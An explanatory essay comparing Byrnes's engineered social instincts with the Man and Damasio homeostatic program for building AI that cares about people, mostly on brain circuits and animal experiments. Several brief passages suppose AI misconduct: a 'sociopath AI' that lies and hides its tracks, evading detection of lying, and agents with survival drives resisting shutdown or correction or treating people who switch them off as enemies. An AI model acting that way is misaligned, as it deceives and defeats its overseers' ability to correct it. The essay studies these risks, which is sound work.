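# How engineered social instincts and homeostatic vulnerability each pick out humans as objects of care

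## Two proposals for machines that care about people

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what people actually want from them. Most alignment researchers work on a system's goals directly, by writing rules for it, training it on examples of good conduct, or correcting it when it misbehaves. Two smaller research programs start from the biology of caring. People and some animals sometimes look after others without being told to or expecting to gain from it. If researchers understood how this happens, they might build a machine whose concern for people arises from its basic design.

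In the first program, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, wants to work out how the inborn brain circuits behind compassion and friendship operate, and then write something like them into the AI's code. In the second, the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio, with a changing group of collaborators, want to give machines an internal condition that can fail, as living bodies have. They expect regard for others to grow out of a machine's stake in its own survival. Byrnes uses "caring" in a fairly strict sense: an agent cares about a person if that person's welfare motivates the agent apart from anything the agent stands to gain. It is less clear whether the second program aims at the same thing.

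### An AI with human social instincts

Byrnes trained as a physicist and works on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the broad competence of a human mind. He concentrates on a hypothetical kind, "brain-like AGI", which would run learning algorithms similar to the brain's. Such a machine would learn by reinforcement, adjusting its behaviour to collect more *reward*. Reward is a number that works like a biscuit in dog training, where a dog that gets one for sitting will sit more often. A piece of code called the reward function determines when reward arrives, and programmers can write it however they like. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes describes the choice of reward function as by far the most important place to intervene.

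On his account, the human brain has a reward function too. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), he divides the brain in two. The *Steering Subsystem*, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, holds circuits that the genome specifies. The *Learning Subsystem*, which includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, starts out random and learns from experience. An *innate drive* is a rule in the Steering Subsystem that makes something rewarding or punishing before any learning. One example is hunger, which Byrnes describes in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, a chapter of his online series on brain-like AGI. A group of cells in the hypothalamus seems to respond to undernourishment by producing the sensation of hunger and making food rewarding, while reducing fertility, growth and sensitivity to pain.

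A *learned concept*, by contrast, is a pattern that the Learning Subsystem has picked up from experience. Byrnes gives the example of an acquaintance called Rita, who makes a remark about politics implying that she thinks the listener is stupid. Taking offence requires knowing who Rita is, how politics works and what people imply without saying. The listener learned all of this over a lifetime, and the cortex stores it as unlabeled patterns of activity. The genome cannot wire a circuit directly to the neurons that represent Rita, because nothing determined in advance which neurons those would be. Yet the remark stings, and Byrnes thinks an inborn circuit causes this reaction. He uses the term *symbol grounding problem* for the question of how fixed circuits respond to the right unlabeled concepts. Any designer who wants to reward an AI for people's happiness, rather than for the taste of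 food, faces the same problem.

Byrnes gives the engineering plan in another chapter of the series, *Two paths forward*. He contrasts "controlled AGI", where designers choose the machine's goals and try to instill them, with "social-instinct AGI", where they install the drives that lead people to behave altruistically some of the time. On the second path, designers don't know the machine's particular goals in advance, so their confidence has to rest on understanding the process that produces those goals.

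Byrnes wants a modified version of human social instincts. He would remove schadenfreude, rage, lust for power and teenage rebellion if possible, and might increase compassion, perhaps beyond the human range. He believes the circuits for compassion and schadenfreude are separable, but he expects side effects from tampering with either and describes the situation as a bit of a mess.

Byrnes argues that the neuroscience is needed because an upbringing, even in a loving family, can only work on what is already there. People have raised wolves and chimpanzees kindly from birth, and some of these animals have still maimed people. He thinks an AI would need both the right innate instincts and the right life experience, and he admits that little is known about either. He suggests that a realistic hope might be to understand the fifth of the circuitry that accounts for four-fifths of human social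 behaviour. The machine would also lack a human body and a human childhood, so we could not assume that human instincts would make it turn out as tolerably well as people do. Someone would have to explain how instinct and experience combine to form moral intuitions, and Byrnes says that the textbook on that subject has yet to be written.

Byrnes pursues such an uncertain plan because of the alternative he foresees. In the *Notes* he imagines that developers have already built a powerful brain-like AGI, and that it is a "ruthless sociopath AI". It pursues its reward, or something close to it, lies and covers its tracks when that helps it, and is indifferent to human welfare. The developers ask what they should put in the reward function instead. Byrnes thinks a good answer exists because the human reward function leads, among much else, to compassion and helpfulness. He regards the division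 of the brain and the grounding problem as solid, but his specific circuits for social instincts as speculative and oversimplified at best.

### Machines with something to lose

The second program began with an objection to how researchers often define intelligence, as the ability to achieve goals. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Man and Damasio (2019) argued that this definition leaves open whose goals they are. A robot can sort parcels, for example, without having any interest in them. They argued that an agent in an unpredictable world should have an overarching goal of its own, self-preservation, as living things do.

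Organisms preserve themselves by keeping their bodies' states compatible with life, a process called *homeostasis*. For example, human body temperature has a *set point*, or target value, near 37 degrees Celsius, and people sweat when they are above it and shiver when they are below it. Designers can use the same idea to motivate an artificial agent. They give it an internal quantity such as energy, choose a set point, and measure how far the current value is from it. That distance is the agent's *homeostatic drive*, and the agent earns reward by reducing it, much as a meal is most welcome to a hungry person.

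Homeostasis alone does not give a machine much to lose. A thermostat holds a room at 20 degrees, but a cold room does not harm the thermostat. An agent is *vulnerable* when its failing internal state makes it less able to look after itself. A person with a high fever, for example, may be too weak to go out and get medicine for it. Man and Damasio looked to soft robotics, which builds robots from pliable materials, for machines that might have a comparable stake in their own bodies. They wrote that feelings in creatures with minds express how well the body is regulating itself, and that a machine with an equivalent process might come to care about what it does or thinks.

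That is care in a narrow sense. Man and Damasio expected such machines to have equivalents of feeling, perform better across a range of environments, and provide a platform for studying consciousness and intelligence. They did not include how the machines would treat anyone else among these expected benefits.

In 2023, Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues, including Man and Damasio, extended the program to how machines treat other people. Their paper, *Preventing antisocial robots*, argued that existing work on artificial empathy promotes sociopathic behaviour in machines. The argument depends on a distinction between two kinds of empathy. *Cognitive empathy* is knowing what another person feels, as when a card player reads worry in an opponent's face and uses it to win. *Affective empathy* is having one's own state changed by the other's, as when a parent's stomach drops at the sight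 of a child falling off a bicycle. Psychologists also recognise a further step, the motive to help, which can follow from either kind of empathy. *Tool or Companion?*, a paper on the psychological risks of conversational AI, lists this separately as "empathic concern".

According to this argument, sociopathy in humans is a failure of feeling. Sociopaths feel little or no concern at another's pain, and although they can learn intellectually how to respond to it, this learning hardly prevents them from doing harm. Developers of artificial empathy have mostly trained systems to do what sociopaths can already do, which is to predict human emotions and perform suitable responses, and have left out the concern that sociopaths lack. In *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, an article for the University of Southern California, where Damasio is a professor, Crable adds that AI lacks even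 the human sociopath's fear of consequences for himself. Threatening an AI with shutdown would not substitute for that fear, since it might only teach the system to avoid detection.

The proposed remedy is an AI that is both vulnerable and empathic in the full sense. Damasio told Crable that such a machine has to choose its actions as though whatever hurts or helps people were also happening to it.

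This diagnosis is fairly persuasive, but the remedy is shakier, at least the part that rests on vulnerability. A human sociopath has a body, gets hungry, feels pain and will die like anyone else, so vulnerability cannot be what he lacks, and adding it to a machine would not by itself turn a sociopathic design into a caring one. The remedy therefore depends on Damasio's other requirement, that harm to others should register as harm to oneself, and that requirement needs a mechanism. Crable sketches one in which programmers would have the AI treat certain internal variables as its "health", which undesired actions would upset and good actions would steady. If that is the design, the programmers have already decided which actions count as harmful, and to whom, and the machine's needs are only a way to enforce that decision.

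In a later paper, *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), again including Damasio, try to derive care for others from vulnerability itself. They describe an agent that is part of the world it acts in and that, unless it resists, drifts toward states from which it cannot recover. Over a long life, such an agent does best by keeping many options open. Other agents can expand or restrict those options, so it benefits from helping reliable partners keep functioning. In time, the researchers argue, the agent may extend the boundary of what it treats as itself to include those partners.

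The claim that partners are useful is plausible, but an agent that protects people because they are useful does not yet care about them in Byrnes's sense, and it would have reason to stop once they ceased to be useful. The second claim, that the agent's self extends to include its partners, is meant to close that gap, but experiments so far give it only qualified support. In the simulations reported in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (Yoshida and Man, 2024), agents with needs of their own helped a partner only when the partner's distress fed directly into their own internal state, a link that the experimenters had built in.

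Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues acknowledge that a machine given a wish to survive might resist shutdown or correction, but argue that a system powerful enough to reshape the world, with no stake in it, may be more dangerous.

### Whom the kindness is for

Both programs use the word "sociopath", and both are based on the view that an AI could understand human feelings perfectly well and still be indifferent to them, so more knowledge of people would not fix the indifference. They differ on what to add. Byrnes treats hunger and compassion as separate drives with separate circuits, so a designer could install compassion without hunger. In the homeostatic program, something like hunger comes first, and compassion develops when an agent begins to count another's hunger as its own.

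Giving a machine a drive to be kind, or needs of its own, does not settle whom it will care about. A machine with a strong drive to relieve suffering still needs some way to tell that the person on a video call can suffer and that the cartoon character in the next window cannot. A machine that must keep its battery charged has no reason, on that ground alone, to favour a person over another machine with a battery. Byrnes openly discusses this problem, which he calls the "moral circle", as one of three ways his plan could go wrong that he has thought about at length.

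Dividing the question into three jobs that any caring agent has to do makes the two designs easier to compare. The division does not come from either program.

- *Selecting* is deciding who counts.
- *Reading* is estimating how those who count are doing.
- *Weighting* is letting that estimate affect the agent's own motivation.

Someone who stops for a lost child in a railway station does all three jobs within a second or so. They recognize the child as a person, unlike the mannequin in the shop window behind her, see and hear that she is frightened, and treat her fear as a reason to miss a train. Each job can also fail on its own. The sociopath of the 2023 argument reads other people's feelings well but gives them no weight. An owner who hugs a cat that hates hugging has selected the cat and cares about it, but misreads it. A child who cries because a doll has been left out in the rain has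 selected the wrong object, at least by adult standards.

Byrnes expects the choice of whom to care about to start from inborn detectors. He argues that humans have simple innate responses to faces, voices and ways of walking, which switch on an internal signal that a fellow human is in mind, and that learning then extends this signal. An AI could have similar detectors, built with ordinary machine learning. In the homeostatic program, the agent's situation should lead it to care about those who have a similar body and similar needs, and whose fortunes are tied to its own, without any detector of persons.

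The two programs differ on which beings an AI should care about. Byrnes leans toward an AGI that cares about people specifically and treats animals well to the extent that people want it to, though he calls this a gut feeling. Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues hope for alignment with sentient life in general. This difference affects what counts as a mistake, whether a *false negative*, in which the agent doesn't care about a being it should, or a *false positive*, in which it cares about something it shouldn't. An AI that gave a dog's distress the same weight as a child's, whatever people wanted, would extend its care further than Byrnes intends, but the dog is clearly among the beings the homeostatic program is meant to cover.

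## How an innate reward gets attached to the learned idea of a person

A machine can care about people only if its reward function responds when a person is involved. This is hard in a brain, as the example of Rita showed, because inborn circuits have to respond to learned concepts that carry no labels. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes caricatures these concepts as entries like "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823 with confidence 0.184".

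The brain's learning algorithm needs a signal to learn from before it can connect the idea of a person to an innate reward. Suppose a toddler's brain has to learn that its pattern for "Grandma" should activate its social circuits. Some signal has to indicate when activating them is correct, and that signal cannot depend on already knowing which pattern means Grandma.

In Byrnes's account, the signal comes from crude detectors that work without learning. These detectors train a second mechanism that can respond to learned concepts, and the brainstem controls attention so that this mechanism learns from the right moments.

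### Crude detectors and the conspecific flag

Byrnes uses spiders to explain the detectors. He proposes that a fixed circuit in the brainstem makes a person jittery when something skitters across their field of view. The circuit detects simple patterns of blobs and movement, so a centipede can set it off, while an odd-looking venomous spider that stays still may not.

The detectors for human faces, voices and ways of walking would be similarly crude. Byrnes argues for them indirectly. Almost all animals have inborn behaviours that they direct at *conspecifics*, members of their own species, such as mating, parenting and fights between males. They could not do this unless something inborn picked conspecifics out. On his account, all these detectors switch on a single signal in the Steering Subsystem, the *conspecific flag*, which means roughly "I am thinking of a fellow human". The flag does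 not identify the person, and it comes on for a bully as readily as for a friend. Reading the other person's feelings takes further circuitry.

Nobody has found the flag, but Byrnes guesses that it is one of the small cell groups in the medial preoptic hypothalamus, which often take part in social behaviour. He suggests first finding one of the detectors, such as the one for faces, and then studying each place it sends signals to. He says in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* that his "armchair hypothesizing" still needs support from experiments and maps of the brain's wiring.

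### How a thought comes to switch on the flag

People also get nervous when someone tells them there is a spider behind them, even though no detector has fired. Byrnes explains this with a mechanism he describes in *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety 4. The short-term predictor*. In his example, a person on a golf course often hears someone yell "Fore!" and gets hit in the face half a second later. After a while, the person flinches at the shout.

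A *short-term predictor* is a learning algorithm that produces such early reactions. It receives *context* signals, which may or may not prove useful, and a *supervisor* signal, which shows the right answer after the fact, and it produces an *output*. In the simplest version, the algorithm tracks which context signals tend to come 0.3 seconds before the supervisor signal and strengthens their connections to the output. This is supervised learning, so each error indicates what the output should have been. In reinforcement learning, the feedback indicates only how good or bad the result was, so the learner has to find out what to change by trial and error.

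Byrnes does not commit himself to a formula for the predictor. The simplest standard rule applies to each context signal that is active at the time:

change in connection strength = learning rate × (target − output)

The target is 1 if the detector is firing and 0 if it isn't. The learning rate sets what fraction of the error each experience corrects. Suppose the toddler has already formed a concept of her grandmother, its connection to the output starts at 0, and the learning rate is 0.5. When the grandmother visits, her face sets off the detector, so the target is 1.

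| Visit | Output | Target | Change | New strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second | 0.5 | 1 | +0.25 | 0.75 |
| Third | 0.75 | 1 | +0.125 | 0.875 |

A week later the toddler's father mentions Grandma, who is at home across town. The toddler's concept of Grandma becomes active, and the predictor outputs 0.875 with no face in view. Byrnes holds that this output can itself switch on the flag, which is his answer to the grounding problem. The predictor's output line is a fixed part of the brain, so the genome can specify where it goes, and experience determines which concepts activate it.

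### Keeping the wrong thoughts out

The toddler's predictor could easily lose what it has learned. If the rule kept running while her grandmother was away, the target would be 0 each time the toddler thought of her grandmother while alone. One such thought would cut the connection from 0.875 to about 0.44, and a second to about 0.22.

The predictor could also learn the wrong association. Byrnes imagines someone daydreaming about Taylor Swift when a spider appears at the edge of their vision. The detector fires and the target jumps to 1, but the active concept is Taylor Swift, so the rule would connect her to the jitters and the predictor would learn nothing about spiders.

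He thinks the brainstem prevents both errors by controlling attention and the learning rate. When the spider detector fires, the eyes and head turn toward the spider, and *involuntary attention* forces the cortex to represent what the eyes are seeing. The daydream stops, the concept of a spider becomes active, and the predictor learns from that. Similarly, if a man is planning dinner when a colleague walks in, his attention jumps to the colleague, so the flag becomes linked to her rather than to dinner. While someone is only imagining or remembering, the learning rate is zero. The predictor still produces an output, but nothing corrects it, so the toddler's connection stays at 0.875 however often she thinks of her absent grandmother.

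Byrnes argues that attention moves much faster than people notice, which would explain why people who daydream may seem to go on seeing the room around them. He points to change blindness, in which people miss large changes in a scene they are looking at. This shows that such shifts of attention could escape notice, but not that they guide learning in the way his account requires. He calls the detectors, the flag and the predictors "rock-solid" in his mind, and feels "pretty good" about the role of attention. He suspects that the chemical messenger acetylcholine is involved, but says he doesn't know the details.

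### Why the reward has to follow the thought

A simpler design would leave out the predictor and have the detectors trigger reward directly. Ordinary reinforcement learning would then extend what was learned to people who are out of sight, but Byrnes argues in *Social drives 1* (2025) that this extension would not last.

A reinforcement learning agent forms expectations about how good or bad each situation is. Suppose that seeing a spider brings a punishment of −1. Hearing that there is a spider behind the sofa involves many of the same concepts, so the agent might at first expect −0.8. This generalisation is *downstream* of the reward signal because it changes the agent's expectation but not the reward itself. No detector has fired, so no punishment arrives, and with a learning rate of 0.5 the expectation shrinks to −0.4, then −0.2, then −0.1. The agent learns that unseen spiders are harmless,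 and that it can avoid the punishment for a visible one by shutting its eyes.

With a predictor in place, generalisation happens upstream of the reward signal. The thought of the spider behind the sofa activates the predictor, which triggers a real punishment. This makes the agent's expectation correct, so the expectation persists.

A household robot that earns reward whenever its camera detects a smiling face might at first also try to please people who are out of the room, because they resemble the people in front of it. With more experience, it would learn that only smiling faces on camera earn reward. A person on the phone would then stop mattering to it, as would anyone its actions might harm next year.

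In *Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes extends this into a broader criticism of AI research, where almost all reward functions in use are what he calls "behaviorist". They depend only on what the agent does and what happens in the world. Such a function punishes an agent for getting caught lying, so the agent can avoid punishment by lying without getting caught. Human social drives also depend on what the person is thinking. Byrnes compares this to a rudimentary form of interpretability, the practice of reading a neural network's internal states.

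Upstream generalisation only partly removes the difficulty, because the predictor also learns. As the toddler example showed, it would unlearn absent people just as quickly if anything corrected it while they were away. The scheme therefore works only if learning stops at the right times, and Byrnes offers less support for this than for the detectors.

### Newborn babies and newly hatched chicks

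Rosa Salva, Farroni and colleagues (2011) tested the idea of inborn detectors directly in *The Evolution of Social Orienting* by showing the same kind of pictures to human newborns and to chicks. One picture was a colour photograph of a woman's face, and the other was a scrambled version with the same colours and mix of coarse and fine detail. Thirteen babies, one to five days old, directed 61% of their glances and 78% of their looking time at the face.

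Those babies had already had at least a day to learn about faces, but the chicks had never seen a face of any kind. They hatched in darkness, and the experimenters covered their eyes during handling. The experimenters then put 40 chicks, one at a time, in the middle of a short runway with a picture at each end. Twenty-nine went to the human face first and 11 to the scrambled picture.

A chick might prefer any recognizable object to a scrambled one, but earlier experiments used harder comparisons. In one that Rosa Salva and colleagues review, chicks preferred a stuffed hen to a box covered with pieces of hen skin, and the hen's head alone attracted them as much as the whole bird. Farroni, Johnson and colleagues found in *Newborns' preference for face-relevant stimuli* that babies preferred an upright face pattern only if the areas around the eyes and mouth were dark. In the leading theory,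 newborns have a rough template of three dark blobs in a triangle on an oval, and a separate process later learns to recognize individuals. Byrnes similarly pairs a detector with a predictor.

The template is not specific to an animal's own species, though. Chicks approached a stuffed duck, and even a stuffed polecat, as readily as a hen. Moving dots that traced a walking cat attracted them as much as dots that traced a walking hen. Japanese macaques that had never seen a face looked at human and monkey faces for equal lengths of time. Young animals usually end up attached to their own kind because those are the animals around them. Upbringing may therefore do much to make the flag specific to conspecifics.

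Imprinting shows how an upbringing can go wrong. Between 13 and 16 hours after hatching, goslings fix on an object and then follow it around. The object is nearly always their mother, but if she is absent, it can be a boot or a box. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes suggests that a crude detector trains a "MOMMY" predictor during those hours, and that the error signal is permanently zero afterward. He offers this as practice in thinking through the algorithms and says he hasn't read the literature deeply.

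In chicks, at least, the process is less final. Chicks that had imprinted on a red box came to prefer a stuffed hen after meeting one, but chicks that started with the hen did not switch to the box. This suggests that the inborn preference keeps influencing the chick after it first forms an attachment. The result fits Byrnes's general idea of a separate detector better than his frozen predictor.

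Other evidence counts against an inborn detector. *Face detection mechanisms* (Kobylkov and Vallortigara, 2024) discusses monkeys raised without seeing faces, which did not develop the usual face areas in the cortex and showed no interest in faces. Kobylkov and Vallortigara respond that such long deprivation may disturb development, and that normally raised monkeys in the same study were drawn to faces before their face areas had formed. *Development of Attention to Faces during the First 3 Years* reports that in most studies, human babies' preference for still pictures of faces disappears between one and three months of age and returns later. A detector that starts the learning and then fades would explain this more easily than one that keeps supplying targets for life.

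### Faces in the superior colliculus

Byrnes places the visual detectors in the superior colliculus, a part of the midbrain that helps direct the eyes. He acknowledges that a neighbouring cell group may do some of the detecting, and warns that papers on the subject can't always be taken at face value.

Several teams have recorded from the superior colliculus in monkeys. Nguyen, Matsumoto and colleagues (2014), in *Neuronal responses to face-like and facial stimuli in the monkey superior colliculus*, found 216 neurons there that responded to pictures, and the fastest responses were to simple face-like patterns. Kobylkov and Vallortigara think it premature to call such early responses specific to faces, because upside-down patterns triggered them just as well as upright ones.

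Better evidence came from *Short-latency preference for faces in the primate superior colliculus* (Yu, Katz and colleagues, 2023; published in *Neuron* in 2024). The researchers recorded from 222 neurons in the superior colliculus while two adult macaques viewed 150 pictures of faces, bodies, hands, fruit and vegetables, and manufactured objects. The categories were matched for contrast, size and level of detail. Within 60 milliseconds, about half of the neurons responded differently to different categories, and almost all of these responded most strongly to faces. Face areas in the cortex usually need 80 to 100 milliseconds. From the neurons' activity at 60 milliseconds, a computer could tell faces from other things with 80% accuracy. This is much like the fast, rough detector that Byrnes describes.

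The team then silenced the lateral geniculate nucleus, the relay that carries signals from the eye to the visual cortex, and the neurons in the colliculus almost entirely stopped responding to pictures of any kind. The Transmitter's *Newly found circuit through visual cortex powers first look at faces* reported that the researchers had expected the face signals to arrive through the colliculus's own connections from the eye. The relay has no known direct link to the colliculus in primates, so the signals had probably been passing through the visual cortex.

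Critics replied in *Does face detection in the superior colliculus rely on input* with other possible explanations, including that silencing the relay had let the colliculus on the other side of the brain suppress its partner. Katz, Yu and Krauzlis (2026) tested this in *Visual activity in primate superior colliculus requires geniculostriate input* by silencing the opposite colliculus as well, and the responses did not come back. With the relay off, visual responses fell in all 115 neurons, by 98% on average, although cells involved in eye movements still fired when the monkeys moved their eyes. Silencing the visual cortex had nearly as strong an effect when the silenced patch covered the whole picture.

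The critics also pointed to blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual cortex still respond to things they cannot consciously see. Katz and colleagues think this ability may depend on the brain rewiring in the weeks or months after an injury, which their short experiments could not test.

These results are awkward for Byrnes because he counts the cortex as part of the brain's learning system. In the comments on *The short-term predictor*, he told a reader that a few inborn connections in the learning areas would make little difference, but maintained that stable instinctive reactions to particular sights would still need a separate sensory system that does not learn. In adult macaques, the main candidate for that system appears to get almost all its visual signals from the cortex. If the cortex learns its patterns from scratch, the symbol grounding problem arises again for a fixed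 detector that reads them.

A fixed circuit could perhaps rely on signals from early visual cortex, which is much more orderly than the areas that store a person's knowledge of Rita. Its basic map of the visual field is present in monkeys at birth. Yu and colleagues built a simple model of this area from filters that respond to edges, and it separated faces from other pictures about as well as the neurons did. However, they trained the last stage of the model on labelled pictures. The model therefore shows that early visual cortex contains the necessary information, but not whether any animal is born with the wiring to use it.

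The monkeys in the 2026 experiments were also between 13 and 16 years old, so a lifetime of seeing faces could have produced their preference. Newborns might use the direct route from the eye, which Katz and colleagues suggest could matter more for development than for adult vision. The direct route is the main one in most other vertebrates, so the chicks may have relied on it too.

The behavioural evidence for an inborn attraction to faces is still good, especially in chicks. But there is now less support for the claim that a primate's brainstem detects faces from raw visual data, without relying on anything the cortex has learned. The experiments did not test voices, touch or smell. In the May 2026 version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes still lists visual heuristics in the superior colliculus among the ideas that neuroscience research supports.

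### Detectors for an AI

Engineers don't have to copy evolution's solution, so an AI could have working detectors even if Byrnes is wrong about the colliculus. The most literal copy would give the AI crude detectors for faces and voices and raise it among people. The chick experiments suggest that the upbringing would matter as much as the detectors, since a rough template matches many things and the learner's surroundings narrow them down. This approach might work for a robot that spent its early life with a family, but a face detector would have nothing to respond to in an AI that spent its early life reading text and exchanging messages with other software.

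Designers could instead train a classifier on many labelled examples of people. Byrnes notes that innate visual detectors are far cruder than modern image classifiers. But a classifier that takes camera images as input recognizes only the people in them. If designers connected it directly to the reward, the agent would learn to disregard anyone off camera. It would be better to use the classifier to train a predictor, which could then respond when the agent thinks of someone who is absent.

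A third approach would skip the detectors and look for the concept of a person inside the trained network. Engineers can examine a network after it has learned, whereas the genome had to specify everything in advance. But an AI that keeps learning may change how it represents people, so engineers would have to keep updating the tool that reads the concept. Each update would again require reliable examples of when the AI is thinking about a person, so this approach would probably need something like the classifier as well.

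In all three cases, the designers have to decide what should trigger the flag. A literal copy of the human arrangement would make an AI respond to its own kind, other AIs. The detectors in Byrnes's mechanism, however, respond to certain sights and sounds whatever kind of creature has them, which is why a chick will run toward a photograph of a woman. They don't compare the other being with the agent, so an AI could have a flag for humans without resembling them. With a trained classifier, the people who label the examples would make much of the decision about what triggers the flag, since they would have to mark whether a chimpanzee, a recorded voice or a chatbot counts as a person.

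## How the innate circuit turns another person's feelings into care or spite

The conspecific flag signals to the Steering Subsystem that a person is in mind, but carries no information about how that person is doing. A fixed circuit would have as much trouble detecting a friend's stress as detecting the friend. She might drum her fingers, send a curt message or go quiet, and an onlooker has to learn what each of these means. Byrnes proposes that the brain first learns to recognize its own feelings, where it can check whether it is right, and then briefly applies the same machinery to someone else.

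### Reading another person with one's own feelings

*Interoception* is the sense of one's own bodily state, including heartbeat, temperature and pain. From these signals the cortex learns concepts such as stress and pleasure. Like everything else the cortex learns, these concepts start out unlabeled, but the brain can label them because the Steering Subsystem has direct access to the body's level of arousal. A short-term predictor can use this to learn which patterns in the cortex go with arousal. In the May 2026 revision of *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes calls this kind of predictor an "interoceptive concept finder". He compares it to a linear probe, a simple tool that AI researchers train to find where a neural network represents something.

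The predictor should learn only while the person is paying attention to their own body. Someone absorbed in a novel may think of rage because the hero is furious, but feel only mildly annoyed. If the predictor learned then, it would start to lose the connection between the concept of rage and real rage. Byrnes used to illustrate this with a daydream about Taylor Swift, but he replaced the example because he had described it "poorly (and somewhat incorrectly)". He still thinks the brain has to solve the problem it illustrated.

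In a reply to a reader, he explains how someone else's smile could activate a predictor that learned only from one's own feelings. Applied to a young girl and her brother, the steps are:

1. The girl feels pleasure at various times, and her cortex forms a concept of it.
2. She notices that she smiles when she is pleased, so her cortex links the concept of smiling to the concept of pleasure.
3. While she is paying attention to her own feelings, the predictor learns that the concept of pleasure goes with real pleasure.
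4. She sees her brother smile. This activates the concept of smiling, which weakly activates the concept of pleasure, which weakly activates the predictor.

The last step works only if the girl's own feelings don't interfere. If she is paying attention to a stomach ache, her concepts of feeling will reflect the ache. Byrnes therefore proposes that the flag reduces her attention to her own body for a fraction of a second. Her concepts of feeling then settle on whatever best fits what else the cortex is representing, which at that moment is the brother. Byrnes calls this a *transient empathetic simulation*. The flag also opens a gate, so that the Steering Subsystem treats the predictor's output as information about someone else. Learning is off during that moment because otherwise the predictor would gradually unlearn the response, which is one reason Byrnes doubts that empathy arises automatically.

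The original 2024 version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* describes an employee who finds it stressful to talk to his tyrannical boss, Zoe. His brain has two predictors of arousal. One uses what he sees, and it learns that Zoe walking toward his desk means stress for him. The other uses his concepts of bodily feeling and learns only when he is paying attention to his own body. It responds when Zoe herself seems stressed, but it doesn't learn that she is stressful to deal with. If she strolls over in high spirits to cancel his holiday, the first predictor responds strongly and the second hardly at all. If he sees her come out of a meeting looking shaken, the second responds.

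Byrnes concedes that even "transient empathetic simulation" may be an overstatement. Seeing Zoe only has to bring the concept of stress to the employee's mind. He doesn't have to imagine being her or feel her stress in his own body.

The mechanism also works only for feelings. If Zoe is looking at a saxophone, the Steering Subsystem can't use that information, because it has no innate signal for saxophones as it does for pain or arousal. Byrnes concludes that social instincts can't respond directly to what another person sees or thinks. Suppose a man doesn't know that his business partner is cheating him. He seems content, so the circuit doesn't immediately make an onlooker upset for him. The onlooker would first have to think about how the man will feel when he learns the truth.

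One reader doubted that thinking "she's happy" has enough in common with being happy for the circuit to work, and suggested that people have innate responses to facial expressions instead. Byrnes replied that "I am juggling" and "you are juggling" are also different thoughts, but both involve the concept of juggling. He added that blind people seem to have normal social intuitions. That is a good argument against an explanation based only on faces, but people could also have innate responses to tones of voice.

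The same reader asked why people don't convince themselves that their friends are happy, if believing it is rewarding. Byrnes answered that what people know and perceive limits what they can think. For example, someone sitting at a desk in Boston generally can't think that they are scuba diving off Madagascar. He accepts that people sometimes deceive themselves about their friends. He said that part of his answer depends on details of brain algorithms that he doesn't want to discuss publicly, so outsiders can't judge that part.

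### From a feeling to a reward

The employee can recognize Zoe's stress without caring about it. On Byrnes's account, his motive comes from a *compassion / spite circuit* in the Steering Subsystem, which combines the feeling he reads in her with two other quantities.

The *friend-or-enemy parameter* is positive for people who seem to be on one's own side and negative for people one hates. At its most negative, it means the other person should be attacked right now. *Arousal* is the onlooker's own brief jump in alertness on noticing someone, so in the Zoe example it depends on the first predictor. It reflects how much seems to be at stake. A predictor of the second kind, trained on pleasure and displeasure, supplies the other person's feeling.

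Byrnes presents the circuit in diagrams. A simplified version in pseudocode would be:

```
if the conspecific flag is on:
    feeling = predicted pleasure (+) or displeasure (−)
else:
    feeling = 0

reward = feeling × friend_or_enemy × arousal
```

Suppose a woman sees three people slip on an icy pavement at different times. Each is badly hurt, and each time she correctly reads the person's feeling as −0.8. All the numbers here are invented.

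| Who fell | Feeling | Friend or enemy | Arousal | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her friend | −0.8 | +1 | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| Her enemy | −0.8 | −1 | 0.5 | +0.4 |
| A stranger | −0.8 | +0.1 | 0.2 | −0.016 |

Her friend's pain is unpleasant for her, which gives her a reason to help, while her enemy's pain is equally pleasant. Selecting and reading worked in both cases, since the flag was on and she read the pain correctly. Only the weighting differed. Spite depends on selecting and reading too, because she would have felt nothing if she had taken her enemy for a mannequin. Making an AI with this circuit better at recognizing people and their feelings would therefore not make it kinder to people it regarded as enemies.

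The stranger's pain bothers her 25 times less than her friend's. This may be tolerable in a person, who has friends and family to look after, but almost everyone on Earth would be a stranger to an AI.

Byrnes added arousal to explain why people react more strongly to some friends than to others. He regards both his neighbour and his boss as friends, but more is at stake with the boss. If each has a friend value of 0.5 and is in pain, scored at −0.8, an arousal of 0.2 for the neighbour gives a reward of −0.08, and an arousal of 0.8 for the boss gives −0.32.

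Some of this arousal comes from what the other person could do to us. Byrnes thinks people react innately to someone tall, because a tall person could beat them up. If an AI's arousal worked the same way, its concern for people might fade as it became more powerful and they became less able to affect it. Designers would need to base the multiplier on something else, such as how much is at stake for the other person.

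### How someone becomes an enemy

Byrnes hasn't worked out how the brain sets the friend-or-enemy parameter, but he expects many innate circuits to affect it. One may shift the parameter toward "friend" for people who are present when good things happen, such as someone who brings food to a hungry person. The agent's own needs would then help determine whom it cares about, as they do in the homeostatic program. But once someone counts as a friend, their pain is unpleasant to the agent in itself, even when they have nothing to offer.

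The parameter can also move the other way. A reader of *Social drives 1* pointed out that people sometimes feel envy when a friend wins an award, although the circuit should make them pleased. Byrnes replied that envy is a kind of frustrated craving and isn't specifically social. If Sally is drinking juice and I can't have any, seeing her reminds me of what I'm missing. Since Sally is causing me an unpleasant feeling, I start to see her as an enemy and look for a reason to blame her. An AI with this mechanism might come to see people as enemies because they refused its requests or switched it off.

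The reader also asked about compassion for enemies and cited an Afghanistan survey from the *People on War* series. According to figures quoted in the comments on *Social drives 1*, 65% of respondents said they would save a surrendering enemy fighter who had killed someone close to them, and 31% said they would not. If the circuit simply changed sign for enemies, respondents would find the fighter's distress pleasant. They might still save him out of religious duty or respect for the rules of war, and what people say in a survey may differ from what they would do. Even so, the circuit can't be the only thing that determines how people treat their enemies.

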